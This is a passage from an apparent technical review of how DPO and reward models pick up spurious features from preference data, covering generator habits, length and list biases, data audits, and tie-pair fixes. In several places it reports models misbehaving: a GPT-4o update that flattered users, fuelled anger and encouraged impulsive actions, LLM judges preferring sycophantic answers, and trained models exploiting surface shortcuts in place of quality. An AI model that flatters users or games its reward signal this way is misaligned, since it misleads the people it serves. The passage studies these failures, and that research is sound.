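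Several habits that are weak signals individually can together reveal which generator wrote a response. Imagine 25 unrelated habits, each found in 60% of one generator's responses and 40% of the other's. Each habit alone has a separation accuracy of only 0.60, but someone who picks the response with more of the 25 habits will correctly identify the first generator's response about 92% of the time.

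The formula also applies to the intended criterion, whose separation accuracy can be surprisingly low. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three pairs of larger and smaller models on grade-school arithmetic problems. In each pair, the larger model answered correctly 6 to 8 percentage points more often. Correctness therefore had a separation accuracy of only 0.53 to 0.54, far below the 0.85 in the imagined example of bold answers.

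As in the linear model, more data of the same kind doesn't help, because $p_c$ and $p_r$ are properties of the generators. The expected separation accuracy is the same for a million pairs as for a thousand.

An average over the whole data set can also hide differences between the models within each subject. Suppose one model uses headings in 90% of its mathematics answers and 20% of its coding answers, and the other model does the reverse. If half of the prompts are mathematics and half are coding, both models use headings 55% of the time, and the separation accuracy is 0.5 overall but 0.85 within each subject. The model in training sees the prompt, so it can learn to favour headings in one subject and avoid them in the other. An audit has to check each subject separately to detect this pattern.

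### When the generators trade places

The label becomes harder to predict if each generator sometimes writes the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one. Curci and colleagues prove a general result for pools of many generators, but two are enough to see how it works. Suppose a judge prefers model A's response to model B's in a share $q$ of the pairs, and the feature doesn't affect the judge's decisions. If the models use the feature at rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, with $p_A$ the larger and $q$ at least one half, then

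$$\text{separation accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(2q - 1)(p_A - p_B)$$

Suppose each pair contains one response from model A, which shows a habit in 90% of its responses, and one from model B, which shows it in 20%. Someone who always picks the response with the habit, and guesses when both or neither have it, will find the chosen response 85% of the time if A's response is always chosen. That accuracy falls to 71% if A's response is chosen 80% of the time, and to 57% if it is chosen 60% of the time. At 50%, the habit gives no information about which response was chosen, even though the same two models wrote all the responses.

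The formula assumes that the feature is unrelated to quality. If stronger models also tend to write longer answers, a judge who looks only at quality will still choose the longer answer more than half the time. Curci and colleagues point out that this leftover correlation comes from the models available and doesn't necessarily shrink as the pool grows.

### What single pairs did to small models

To test the theory, Curci and colleagues started from the preference data for a small open model, OLMo 2 1B. Several models had written the original responses, and a language model had judged them. The researchers kept the prompts but replaced the responses with new ones from one larger and one smaller model. They did this with five pairs of generators, then trained small and medium-sized models with DPO.

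The table shows how often the chosen response was longer and how much training changed the average benchmark score. The third column is an average over four trained models and seven benchmarks. The last column covers four benchmarks for OLMo 2 1B after SFT, the model the data was designed for.

| Training data | Chosen response longer | Change, four models | Change, OLMo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, many generators and a judge | 55% | +2.5 | +4.80 |
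| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | 0.0 | +0.46 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81% | +0.1 | +0.67 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | +0.5 | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | +0.5 | −0.88 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 44% | +1.0 | −0.44 |

On average, the five single pairs lowered the score of OLMo 2 1B by 0.14 points, while the original data raised it by 4.80. Length can't be the main reason for the poor results. It separates chosen from rejected responses well in the Qwen and Gemma pairs, but the OLMo pairs show almost no length bias and also fell far short of the original data. The researchers also used a version of the DPO loss that divides by response length, which should have weakened a length shortcut.

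They therefore looked for other patterns in the answers to arithmetic problems. They gave a simple classifier only eleven style markers, such as bold text, numbered lists and hash signs before the final answer. Its AUROC was 83% for an OLMo pair of generators with little length bias and 100% for another pair that they had picked as an extreme case. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a random chosen response higher than a random rejected one, so 50% is chance. These results don't show that the DPO-trained models used those markers.

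Evidence from training also supports this conclusion but is open to other explanations. On single-pair data, the implicit reward ranked the chosen response above the rejected one about 27 percentage points more often than on the original data, yet benchmark scores hardly improved. Curci and colleagues interpret this as the model exploiting the generators' habits. The difference in quality between chosen and rejected responses probably changed too, because the researchers had replaced all the responses, although they argue that it stayed the same. Responses from a 4-billion-parameter model and a 0.6-billion-parameter one may differ in quality much more clearly than two responses from the original pool, which would make them easier to rank.

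The near-zero changes may also understate the harm. High learning rates on single-pair data often damaged the models badly, so the researchers added lower rates to their search and kept the setting that did best on separate validation tasks. When training does harm, this procedure favours the setting that changes the model least. A final score close to the starting score may mean only that the selected run barely trained the model.

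### Nine generators instead of two

Curci and colleagues tested only indirectly whether the style markers caused the poor results, because they considered it impractical to change the markers directly and retrain with such varied data. They reasoned that if the habits of individual generators were the cause, adding generators without adding a judge should help.

Researchers sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score. For each prompt, they picked two tiers at random, drew one model from each, and labelled the higher-tier model's response as chosen. The table shows the change in average score for each trained model.

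| Trained model | Single pairs, average | Nine generators | Original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Three of the four models did better with nine generators than with the average single pair, though none did as well as with the original data. The improvement came largely from one benchmark, IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about its output. Without IFEval, two models did better with nine generators than with single pairs and two did worse.

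The new pool also contained different models, so the number of generators was not the only change. The researchers had ranked the nine generators partly by their IFEval scores, which would help explain a gain on that benchmark even if habits had no effect. For a closer comparison, they mixed seven of the generators from the single-pair experiments. The average changes were +0.79, +1.21, +0.11 and +0.49, in the same order as the table. Three of the four models did better than with the single pairs, each by less than half a point.

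Even with generators added in this way, the model that wrote a response still predicted its label. Models in the top tier wrote only chosen responses, models in the bottom tier wrote only rejected ones, and models in the middle tier wrote both. Someone who could recognise all nine models and knew their tiers could label every pair correctly. But any single habit became less useful for predicting the label, because the generators of the chosen responses didn't all share it. If the mechanism is the one Curci and colleagues propose, the gain must come from this reduction.

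### A training loss close to zero

Safety training provides another case. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of building preference pairs for the same 10,000 safety-related prompts. They trained six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the pairs from each method, then used a language model to judge how often the trained models gave harmful answers to 100 harmful requests.

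| Chosen response | Rejected response | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mean of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 56% | 66% | 54% |
| A larger open model's | The model's own | 50% | 68% | 55% |
| Preferred response from an existing data set | The model's own | 64% | 68% | 57% |
| Best of six similar models' | Worst of the same six | 26% | 40% | 28% |
| Best of eleven models' | Worst of the same eleven | 30% | 39% | 22% |
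| Preferred response from an existing data set | The response it had beaten | 27% | 41% | 26% |
| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | 16% | 29% | 14% |

When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the model in training wrote the rejected ones, the DPO loss fell to almost zero within the first few steps. When the model wrote both responses, the loss fell slowly. A linear classifier could separate GPT-4o's responses from the model's own with almost no errors. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned superficial differences between the generators instead of what makes a response safe. Safety was best when the pairs were moderately separable, perhaps because the model learns little from responses that hardly differ.

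Wang and colleagues use a different baseline from Curci and colleagues, so their results conflict less than they seem to. The title of Wang and colleagues' paper suggests that more generators make things worse, but their best data has one model writing both responses in every pair, so the generator can't predict the label. The generator always predicts the label in Curci and colleagues' worst data, because one model writes all the preferred responses and another writes all the rejected ones.

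The results in the table also have a simpler explanation. In the three types of data with rates above 50%, nobody compared the chosen response with the rejected one, whereas a reward model or human annotators did in the other four. All the models had already been through SFT that included safety data, so their own rejected responses may often have been good refusals. Training against good refusals would make a model less safe even if it learned no stylistic shortcut. Separating the two explanations would require pairs in which GPT-4o always writes the chosen response and a judge has confirmed that it is safer. The paper mentions a variant in which a reward model ranks GPT-4o's responses against the model's own, but doesn't report results for it.

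Wang and colleagues tried to find the shortcut by removing possible features one at a time. They used the pairs that combined preferred responses from an existing data set with the model's own responses, not the pairs with GPT-4o. The rate of harmful answers was 51% before any change, 49% after they matched the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses, 60% after they removed stray formatting, and 53% after they kept only pairs with equal scores for relevance.

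None of these changes fixed the model. A shortcut is still possible, because a generator's text has many recurring features and removing one leaves the others. But the experiments didn't identify any feature that the models relied on, so the shortcut explanation remains an inference from the low loss and the easy separation. With only 100 test requests, a rate near 50% is also uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the experiments could have missed a modest improvement.

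*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a comparison that changed fewer things at once. In both versions of the safety data, the chosen responses were refusals of unsafe requests. People wrote the refusals in one version, and the model itself wrote them in the other after being instructed to refuse. Training on the human refusals made the model refuse too often and lose other skills, while training on its own refusals taught it to refuse unsafe requests without these side effects. The developers point out that their model assigned very low probability to the human refusals. This alone could do harm, since DPO must change a model more to make improbable text likely.

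### Where the two-model recipe works

Geng and colleagues got much better results from a single pair of generators. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the version of Tülu 3 before preference training, on about 265,000 pairs and tested it on eleven benchmarks.

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
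| Original Tülu 3 data, many generators and a judge | 63.0 |

The best single pair of models matched the original data, even though the model that wrote the chosen responses had only 3 billion parameters. The recipe also raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT's average score from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 from training on that model's own preference data. The generator's identity predicted the label at least as well as it did in Curci and colleagues' experiments.

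Nobody has established why the results differ so much, but length may have played a part. In Geng and colleagues' best data, the chosen responses were slightly shorter on average (709 tokens against 777), probably because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it hit the limit. But size-based pairs can still be useful when they have a strong length bias. *Olmo 3* found that size-based pairs and pairs judged by a GPT model improved different skills, and combined the two. Before filtering, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the size-based pairs, and at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the judged pairs, so using a judge hadn't removed the bias.

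Sun and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, which had already been through post-training, on single pairs. In three separate runs, each using a different pair, its average score on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 72.5 to 73.3, 74.7 and 77.2. A later attempt with a family of search models lowered the score on a question-answering benchmark by 1.3 points.

A wider capability gap between the generators can even help. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on solutions to mathematics problems. A 3-billion-parameter model wrote all the rejected solutions, while models ranging from 4 to 49 billion parameters wrote the chosen ones. Mathematics scores hardly depended on which model wrote the chosen solutions, but science and programming scores rose steadily as that model became more capable.

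The researchers also had a language model grade the solutions from 1 to 5 on several aspects of reasoning. For step coherence, meaning whether each step follows from the last, the average gap between chosen and rejected solutions grew from 0.96 to 2.08 points. A wider gap between the generators usually also makes them easier to tell apart, so the stronger model's habits evidently didn't cancel out the benefit of its better reasoning.

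In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues had a single model write both solutions in every pair and varied only whether each was correct. They tried all four combinations, even pairs in which the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one was right. All four raised the mathematics score from about 71.1. The score rose most, to 73.0, when the chosen solution was correct and the rejected one was incorrect, and least, to 71.9, when both were incorrect.

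It is puzzling that the model improved when trained to prefer incorrect solutions over correct ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the model learns comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. But wrong solutions should on average contain worse reasoning, so preferring them should do harm. DPO may have had some general effect that didn't depend on the labels, which a run with random labels could have shown. The gains are also small, and the researchers kept the best checkpoint from each run, which would tend to raise all four scores.

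### Does it matter whether the generator predicts the label?

These results would be consistent with each other if preference training went wrong when the generator predicted the label and went well when it didn't. The table lists six comparisons that test this idea, and its middle column shows how fully the generators determine the label in each of the two data sets.

| Comparison | Labels determined by generator | Better result |
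|---|---|---|
| Curci and colleagues: single pair or original data | All / not all | Original data |
| Wang and colleagues: GPT-4o over own responses or own over own | All / none | Own over own |
| Curci and colleagues: two generators or nine | All / all | Nine, for three of four models |
| Sun and colleagues: one pair or three pairs mixed | All / all | No difference on average |
| Geng and colleagues: labels by size or by GPT-4o | All / about 80% | Almost no difference |
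| Lee and colleagues: two small generators or one strong one | All / none | Almost no difference |

The first two rows fit the idea, although a change of labelling method could explain both. *Index SLM Technical Report* also fits the idea, since the model's own refusals worked better than human ones.

In the third row, the generators determine every label in both data sets, so the idea predicts no difference. If the gain is real, dilution of individual habits explains it better. But dilution should also have helped in the fourth row, where Sun and colleagues mixed the data from their three pairs. The mixture scored 74.9 on the reasoning benchmarks, almost the same as the three pairs' separate average of 75.1.

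The fifth row is stronger evidence against the idea, because only the labels changed. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their best data, and its labels matched the size-based ones in 80.5% of pairs. That would reduce the separation accuracy of a habit with rates of 90% and 20% from 0.85 to 0.71. Yet the model's average score fell only from 63.4 to 62.9 with the new labels. GPT-4o may have introduced a bias of its own, since the model trained on its labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer on one benchmark that penalises length.

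In the last row, Lee and colleagues compared two data sets. In one, a pair of small models wrote the solutions, and the label always depended on which model wrote which solution. In the other, the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 wrote both solutions and a program checked which was correct, so the generator did not determine any labels. Models trained on the two data sets still performed about equally well on mathematics.

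Training can therefore succeed even when the model that wrote a response predicts its label. Geng and colleagues' largest experiment shows this most clearly. They built 21 data sets from every pairing of seven Qwen2.5 models and always labelled the larger model's response as chosen, so the generator determined every label. The results still ranged from large gains to losses. Scores rose with the average difference in quality between the responses, as graded by GPT-4o, until the gap reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, and then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data, which came from many generators, followed the same trend. The two data sets that did harm paired the 72-billion-parameter model with each of the two next-largest models.

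A better explanation is that DPO teaches a model the whole difference between the generators, which can include useful traits as well as spurious ones. Coherent reasoning, for example, helps to identify larger models, but developers also want the model to learn it. DPO can also teach harmful traits. Geng and colleagues found that training on their best data lowered the model's average safety score from 93.2 to 85.5. They suspect this happened because the 3-billion-parameter generator, whose responses were labeled as preferred, was less safe than the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

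This account fits most of the successes and allows for failures when the generators differ mainly in style. It doesn't explain why incorrect-over-correct pairs helped, or why Curci and colleagues' pairs helped OLMo 2 1B so little even though the generators differed greatly in capability.

None of these studies ran a more decisive experiment, which would use the same two generators throughout. Researchers would collect several responses from each model and have a judge score them. They would then build two data sets with the same average difference in judged quality between chosen and rejected responses. The larger model would write every chosen response in one data set and half of them in the other. Any difference between the models trained on these data sets would then come from how well knowing which model wrote a response predicts its label.

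## Surface features in human preference data and deployed models

Surface features in ordinary preference data predict the label much less well than a planted keyword or the habit of a single generator, which can mark nearly every chosen response. In the open data sets mentioned at the start, the longer response was chosen in only 56% to 63% of pairs. To find out whether such weak signals matter, researchers have examined existing data sets and models.

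Length was the first surface feature to attract attention, and Singhal and colleagues described its correlation with preference labels in *A Long Way to Go* (2024). Zhang and colleagues reported in *From Lists to Emojis* (2025) that preferences for lists, emojis and other style markers are widespread in reward models, and that further training easily amplifies them. Newer reward models still have these preferences. The one that Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained in 2026 did worse than chance on RM-Bench when the wrong answer was more elaborate than the right one. *SteerRM* (2026) proposes a way to suppress format preferences inside existing reward models.

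### One trait at a time

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five traits: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily). For each trait, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, then used Reber and colleagues' double rewriting method to produce two versions of each answer, one with more of the trait and one with less. Three people compared the two versions, and the majority vote determined which one was preferred. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the same versions. All four were trained on Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs.

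On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of raters on 39.4% of pairs. The average hides large differences between the traits.

| Trait | Reward models chose the version with more of it | Raters chose the version with more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Less often than the raters | About 50% |

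The reward models strongly favored lists, but so did the raters. Jargon barely affected the models' scores, which was an error because the raters disliked it. Length and vagueness were the only features that the models tended to favor and the raters mostly rejected.

Flattery was a bigger problem when general-purpose language models acted as judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the more sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time. Developers often use such models to label preference pairs, so the labels could favor flattery even where people don't.

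Part of the 39.4% is probably noise. A model that chooses the altered version more often than the raters do must disagree with them at least as often as the difference between the two rates. That difference averaged 20.5 points, so nearly half of the disagreement comes from cases in opposite directions that cancel out in the rates. The raters often disagreed with each other too. The paper's agreement figures imply that, leaving out ties, all three voted the same way on only about 16% of the length pairs. Agreement was much higher for vagueness, at about 57%, but the researchers rated those pairs themselves because the questions required specialist knowledge.

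### How a mild imbalance grows

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs. When only one response in a pair used a list, that response was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

Even if training works perfectly, an imbalance of this size can produce far more lopsided choices. A reward model whose only feature is jargon would learn to give the response with jargon a 54.4% chance of winning, just as in the data. But when it has to pick a winner, it picks the response with the higher score, so between two otherwise equal responses it would pick the one with jargon 100% of the time. Training a language model against these scores can exaggerate the trait further, much as DPO did with bold headings.

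Rewritten pairs make this effect easy to see because they lack most of the other differences that would normally outweigh such a small lead. But the raters judged the same pairs, so the design of the test can't explain why they and the reward models differed. Across the five traits, the average correlation between having more of a trait and being preferred was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for the raters.

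Lists, a trait about which the models and raters agreed, probably account for much of the +0.36 average. When one version in every pair has more of a trait, the correlation is roughly twice the choice rate minus one. That gives +0.79 for structure and +0.20 for length.

The training data also explains some of the preferences better than others. Both the labels and the models favoured lists. But the reward models also favoured length, which the training labels apparently didn't. The correlation between length and the label in the training sample was about the same as among the raters, who chose the longer version only a third of the time. The leakage that Moya and colleagues describe could produce a preference for length without any imbalance. So could a link between length and another favoured trait, or a preference the network had acquired in pretraining. Comparing the four reward models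 can't separate these explanations because they all shared one training collection.

### When length is part of quality

If annotators prefer long answers because they contain more, a reward model that ignored length might lose a useful clue.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, offer a definition that takes this objection into account. They start from a list of features and call one spurious if the true quality of a response doesn't depend on it once the prompt and all the other features are known. Suppose an answer's quality is the number of relevant facts it contains, and each fact takes about 20 words. If the list includes both the number of facts and length, length is spurious, because padding an answer without adding facts doesn't improve it. If the list leaves out the number of facts, length counts as relevant, because longer answers are better on average.

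The conclusion therefore depends on what the researchers measure. Lamparth and colleagues add that collecting more preferences doesn't remove the ambiguity, because many reward functions can explain the same comparisons. For example, one might reward length, while another might reward the facts that longer responses contain.

Rewriting is one way to separate the two. Bharadwaj and colleagues told the language model to make each answer longer and change nothing else. If raters prefer the longer version, they place some value on length itself. But it is hard to lengthen a text without changing its content or tone. In the printed example, the short answer lists three benefits of regular exercise in plain words. The long one also mentions jogging, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol, all in one ponderous sentence. The raters may have disliked the prose more than the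 length, and the extra facts may have raised the reward models' scores.

Whether lists count as spurious depends on the standard used. By Moya and colleagues' definition, they weren't spurious for these raters, who preferred answers that had them. A developer might still consider them spurious if users choose lists at a glance but learn more from prose. Preferences also differ between people. In Community Alignment, a data set of conversations about values, most annotators preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18%, based on a statistical model, preferred paragraphs.

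### Audits without a list of suspects

The 18% comes from *What's In My Human Feedback?* by Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), who wanted to find out what preference data rewards without choosing beforehand which traits to check. An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), had a language model write principles that would explain the labels. Movva and colleagues instead used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that turns a long list of numbers into a few active features, many of which match concepts people recognise.

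They turned each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted one response's list from the other's, and trained the autoencoder on the differences. It had 32 features, about four of which were active for any pair. A language model described how the two responses differed, based on five pairs in which a feature was strong, and a second model tested that description on other pairs. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, holding the difference in word count constant.

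The table gives some results for five data sets. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dialogue data, and LMArena collects votes from users who compare two chatbots' answers.

| Data set | Feature of the response | Change in win rate | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 points | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points | 23% |
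| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 points | 10% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 points | 10% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points | 13% |

These features separate chosen from rejected responses only weakly. If formatting distinguishes the two responses in 45% of LMArena pairs, and the formatted one wins 59.5% of those, 19 points more than the other, then the separation accuracy of formatting is about 0.54. Sustainability has a much larger effect where it occurs, but it is so rare that its separation accuracy is only about 0.52.

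The result for sustainability is also a natural example of a spurious feature. Three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmental concerns is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. The annotators were penalising answers that strayed from the question, but a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability itself, even when a user asks about it.

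The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, because their representation of the text was unlikely to capture whether an answer was correct. The audit therefore can't compare a surface feature's effect on preferences with the effect of correctness.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched for features that a computer can check exactly. They showed GPT-4o examples with the labels hidden and asked it to propose surface patterns as short rules, such as "more than 300 words". They kept a rule only if it was associated with the label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. Their data sets included RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models with six subsets. The odds ratio in the table is the odds of the stated label for responses with the pattern, divided by the odds for responses without it.

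| Subset | Pattern in the response | Associated label | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 |
| Safety | Apologetic words, such as "sorry" | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Mathematics | The phrase "step by step" | Chosen | 3.75 |
| Factuality | Markdown section headers | Chosen | 2.83 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.00 |

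In the sixth subset, on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed.

A pattern can have an odds ratio well above 1 even when fewer than half of the responses containing it were chosen. In the factuality subset, 47% of responses with section headers were chosen, and the odds ratio implies that about 24% of those without headers were.

Ravuru and Srivastava say that the results for Focus and Ties recover the known biases of reward models towards format and length, but the direction is reversed. Reward models are known to prefer long, heavily formatted answers, whereas here those traits mark the rejected side. A reward model with the usual bias would lose points on Focus, so that subset partly tests whether a model avoids the bias. But a model could also do well there for the wrong reason, if it simply penalized long answers.

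Some of the patterns may not be spurious. In the safety subset, refusing may well be the right response, and only the apologetic wording that commonly begins a refusal is incidental. Among the Ties responses, the names of the school houses from *Harry Potter* were associated with the chosen label, which Ravuru and Srivastava attribute to annotation noise. A simpler explanation is that a prompt asked for one of the houses, so the names were correct answers.

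### From the labels to the model

That audit of RewardBench 2 tested no reward model, so its results describe only the data. Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments on another task show how far the data and a model can diverge. They searched MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence supports, contradicts or leaves open the second, and found ten surface patterns that predicted the label. They then edited the sentences to remove each pattern while preserving the correct answer, and measured how the predictions of two trained classifiers changed.

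The classifier built on BERT, a language model, relied on nine of the ten patterns, while the one built on its successor RoBERTa relied on six. Both had learned from the same examples, so nobody could have predicted this difference from the data. Neither classifier relied on the pattern that combined a word like "always" in the first sentence with a word like "never" in the second, although it had an odds ratio of 10.01.

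A reward model's scores alone can't show which features it uses, because formatted answers may also differ from unformatted ones in other ways. Only changing the responses or the training data can show this, and even then an edit may change several features at once, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge about their own edits.

Movva and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the training data. They first trained a reward model on LMArena, where users tend to vote against refusals, including refusals of harmful requests. It scored 8.9% on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. After they reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs that showed this pattern most strongly, a newly trained reward model scored 46.2%, so the original labels must have contributed to the low score. Because the voters apparently did prefer the unsafe answers, this isn't a clear case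 of a shortcut. The reward model learned a preference that a developer wouldn't want.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an audit can predict what a model will learn from DPO. They started with Llama-3.1-8B after SFT on Dolci, the post-training data of OLMo 3, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's internal activity. They measured how much more active each cluster of features was on the chosen responses in Dolci's preference pairs than on the rejected ones. After DPO on the same pairs, they measured how much each cluster's activity had changed in the model's own answers. The differences between chosen and rejected responses explained about 90% of the variation in those changes ($R^2 = 0.9$).

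This is much stronger evidence than a correlation with the labels, because the prediction was about what the model wrote after training. Predictions about particular kinds of prompt were less accurate ($R^2 = 0.58$), partly because some kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. The result doesn't isolate the effect of any single feature, because when the researchers tried to stop the model from learning one style, such as bold text, its use of emojis, tables and other formatting usually changed too.

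The audit also found faults that nobody had planted. Some pairs favoured complying with unsafe requests, and the model resisted such requests less after DPO. Others favoured flattering replies to people with speculative physics theories, and DPO made such replies more common. On general tests of sycophancy, however, the model had already scored high after SFT and DPO changed the score only slightly, so these preference pairs were not the main source of its flattery in general.

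### Two habits of deployed models

OpenAI has publicly described how two such habits got into its products. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

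OpenAI later gave a longer account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the user ratings had probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and didn't report testing each change separately.

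The episode supports the claim that user approval can reward flattery. It is much weaker evidence about preference pairs, because a thumbs-up rates a single response, which is closer to the data that KTO uses than to a comparison between two answers to the same prompt. The ratings were also only one of several suspected causes.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between two answers and how much they used the product. The results were good. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no dedicated test for sycophancy and released the model. Measuring whether users like an answer can't show that a model has learned to please them at the expense of other things.

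The second habit was using goblins and gremlins in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT's output.

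OpenAI compared answers to the same problem from reinforcement learning, some containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and some not. In 76.2% of the data sets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for answers containing either word. This correlation doesn't show whether the reward responded to the words themselves or to a playful style that often included them. Testing that would require adding one of the words to an answer and changing nothing else.

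OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy setting, but during training mentions of the creatures also increased without it, at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI then used some of the models' answers as SFT examples, and it found many goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures even more often than its predecessor.

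The documented causes here are a reward and SFT. OpenAI mentions preference data only as another place where such answers could be reused, so the case doesn't show that preference pairs taught any model to write about goblins. Bhalla and colleagues came closer to testing that in their own experiment. They altered 5% of the SFT data so that the responses mentioned goblins, and for 5% of the DPO prompts they added preference pairs in which only the chosen response mentioned them. The resulting model discussed goblins in half of its answers to a set of benchmark tasks. Because the researchers altered both stages, the result doesn't show how much the pairs contributed.

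## What happens when the link between feature and label is broken

If developers break only the link between a feature and the label, and the resulting model behaves differently, the original model must have relied on the feature. Attempts to repair preference data therefore also test for shortcuts, although most repairs change more than one thing.

### A coin toss between equal answers

Moya and colleagues break the link with tie pairs, each made up of two equally good responses that differ in a spurious feature. For the question about the Clifton bridge, the two could be "Brunel designed it" and "Brunel designed it, and it opened in 1864." Developers toss a coin to decide which response to label as chosen, then mix these pairs with the ordinary ones and run DPO as usual.

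In the log-linear model, the criterion's entry in $\Delta$ is zero for a tie pair, so the pair doesn't push on the criterion's weight. The year's entry is +1 or −1, depending on the coin. Before training, the pushes in the two directions are equally strong and cancel on average, so ties don't teach the model to favour or avoid years.

The pushes no longer cancel once the model has given the year some weight. Suppose the weight is 3 and $\beta$ is 1. If the coin picked the response with the year, the model already ranks the pair correctly, and the factor $1 - \sigma(\text{margin})$ that scales the push is about 0.05. If the coin picked the other response, the factor is about 0.95. The downward push is about 20 times as strong as the upward one, so on average the ties pull the weight down. They would pull a negative weight up in the same way, and the pull stops only when the weight reaches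 zero.

In example A, a keyword fitted every label and the criterion fitted 80% of them, so the keyword's weight grew without limit. If ties make up 30% of the data, the keyword's best weight is 1.51, and the criterion's weight rises from 0.69 to 0.86. The model still fails the reversed test, where only the worse answer has the keyword, because it gives the better answer a 34% chance. If ties make up half of the data, the keyword's weight is about 0.9 and the criterion's about 1.0, which raises that chance to 52%. As the share of ties grows further, the criterion's weight approaches 1.39, the value it would have had without the keyword.

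Moya and colleagues prove a general bound on this shrinkage, again for small margins and under one further technical condition. For a single spurious feature, it is

$$\frac{|w_s|\ \text{with ties}}{|w_s|\ \text{without ties}} \;\le\; \frac{\alpha\lambda}{\alpha\lambda + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of ordinary pairs in the mixture and $1-\alpha$ is the share of ties. $\lambda$ is the mean squared difference in the spurious feature between the two responses of an ordinary pair, and $\sigma^2$ is the same quantity for ties (unrelated to the function $\sigma$). With 30% ties and $\sigma^2$ five times as large as $\lambda$, the bound is 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or 0.32, so at least two thirds of the spurious weight disappears. With the same share of ties but $\sigma^2$ equal to $\lambda$, the bound is 0.70. Even 10% ties would give a lower bound, 0.64, if $\sigma^2$ were five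 times $\lambda$.

Simulations with linear models matched the bound. Even when the two responses differed slightly in quality, the spurious weights shrank, and the criterion's weights moved towards the values they would have had without spurious features.

### A neural network and a choice of hotels

Moya and colleagues then tested ties in a setting where the theory no longer applies exactly. They generated artificial options with some features that reflected quality and others that were only correlated with it. A fixed random network mixed all the features, so no single input corresponded to either kind. They then trained a second network to rank the options.

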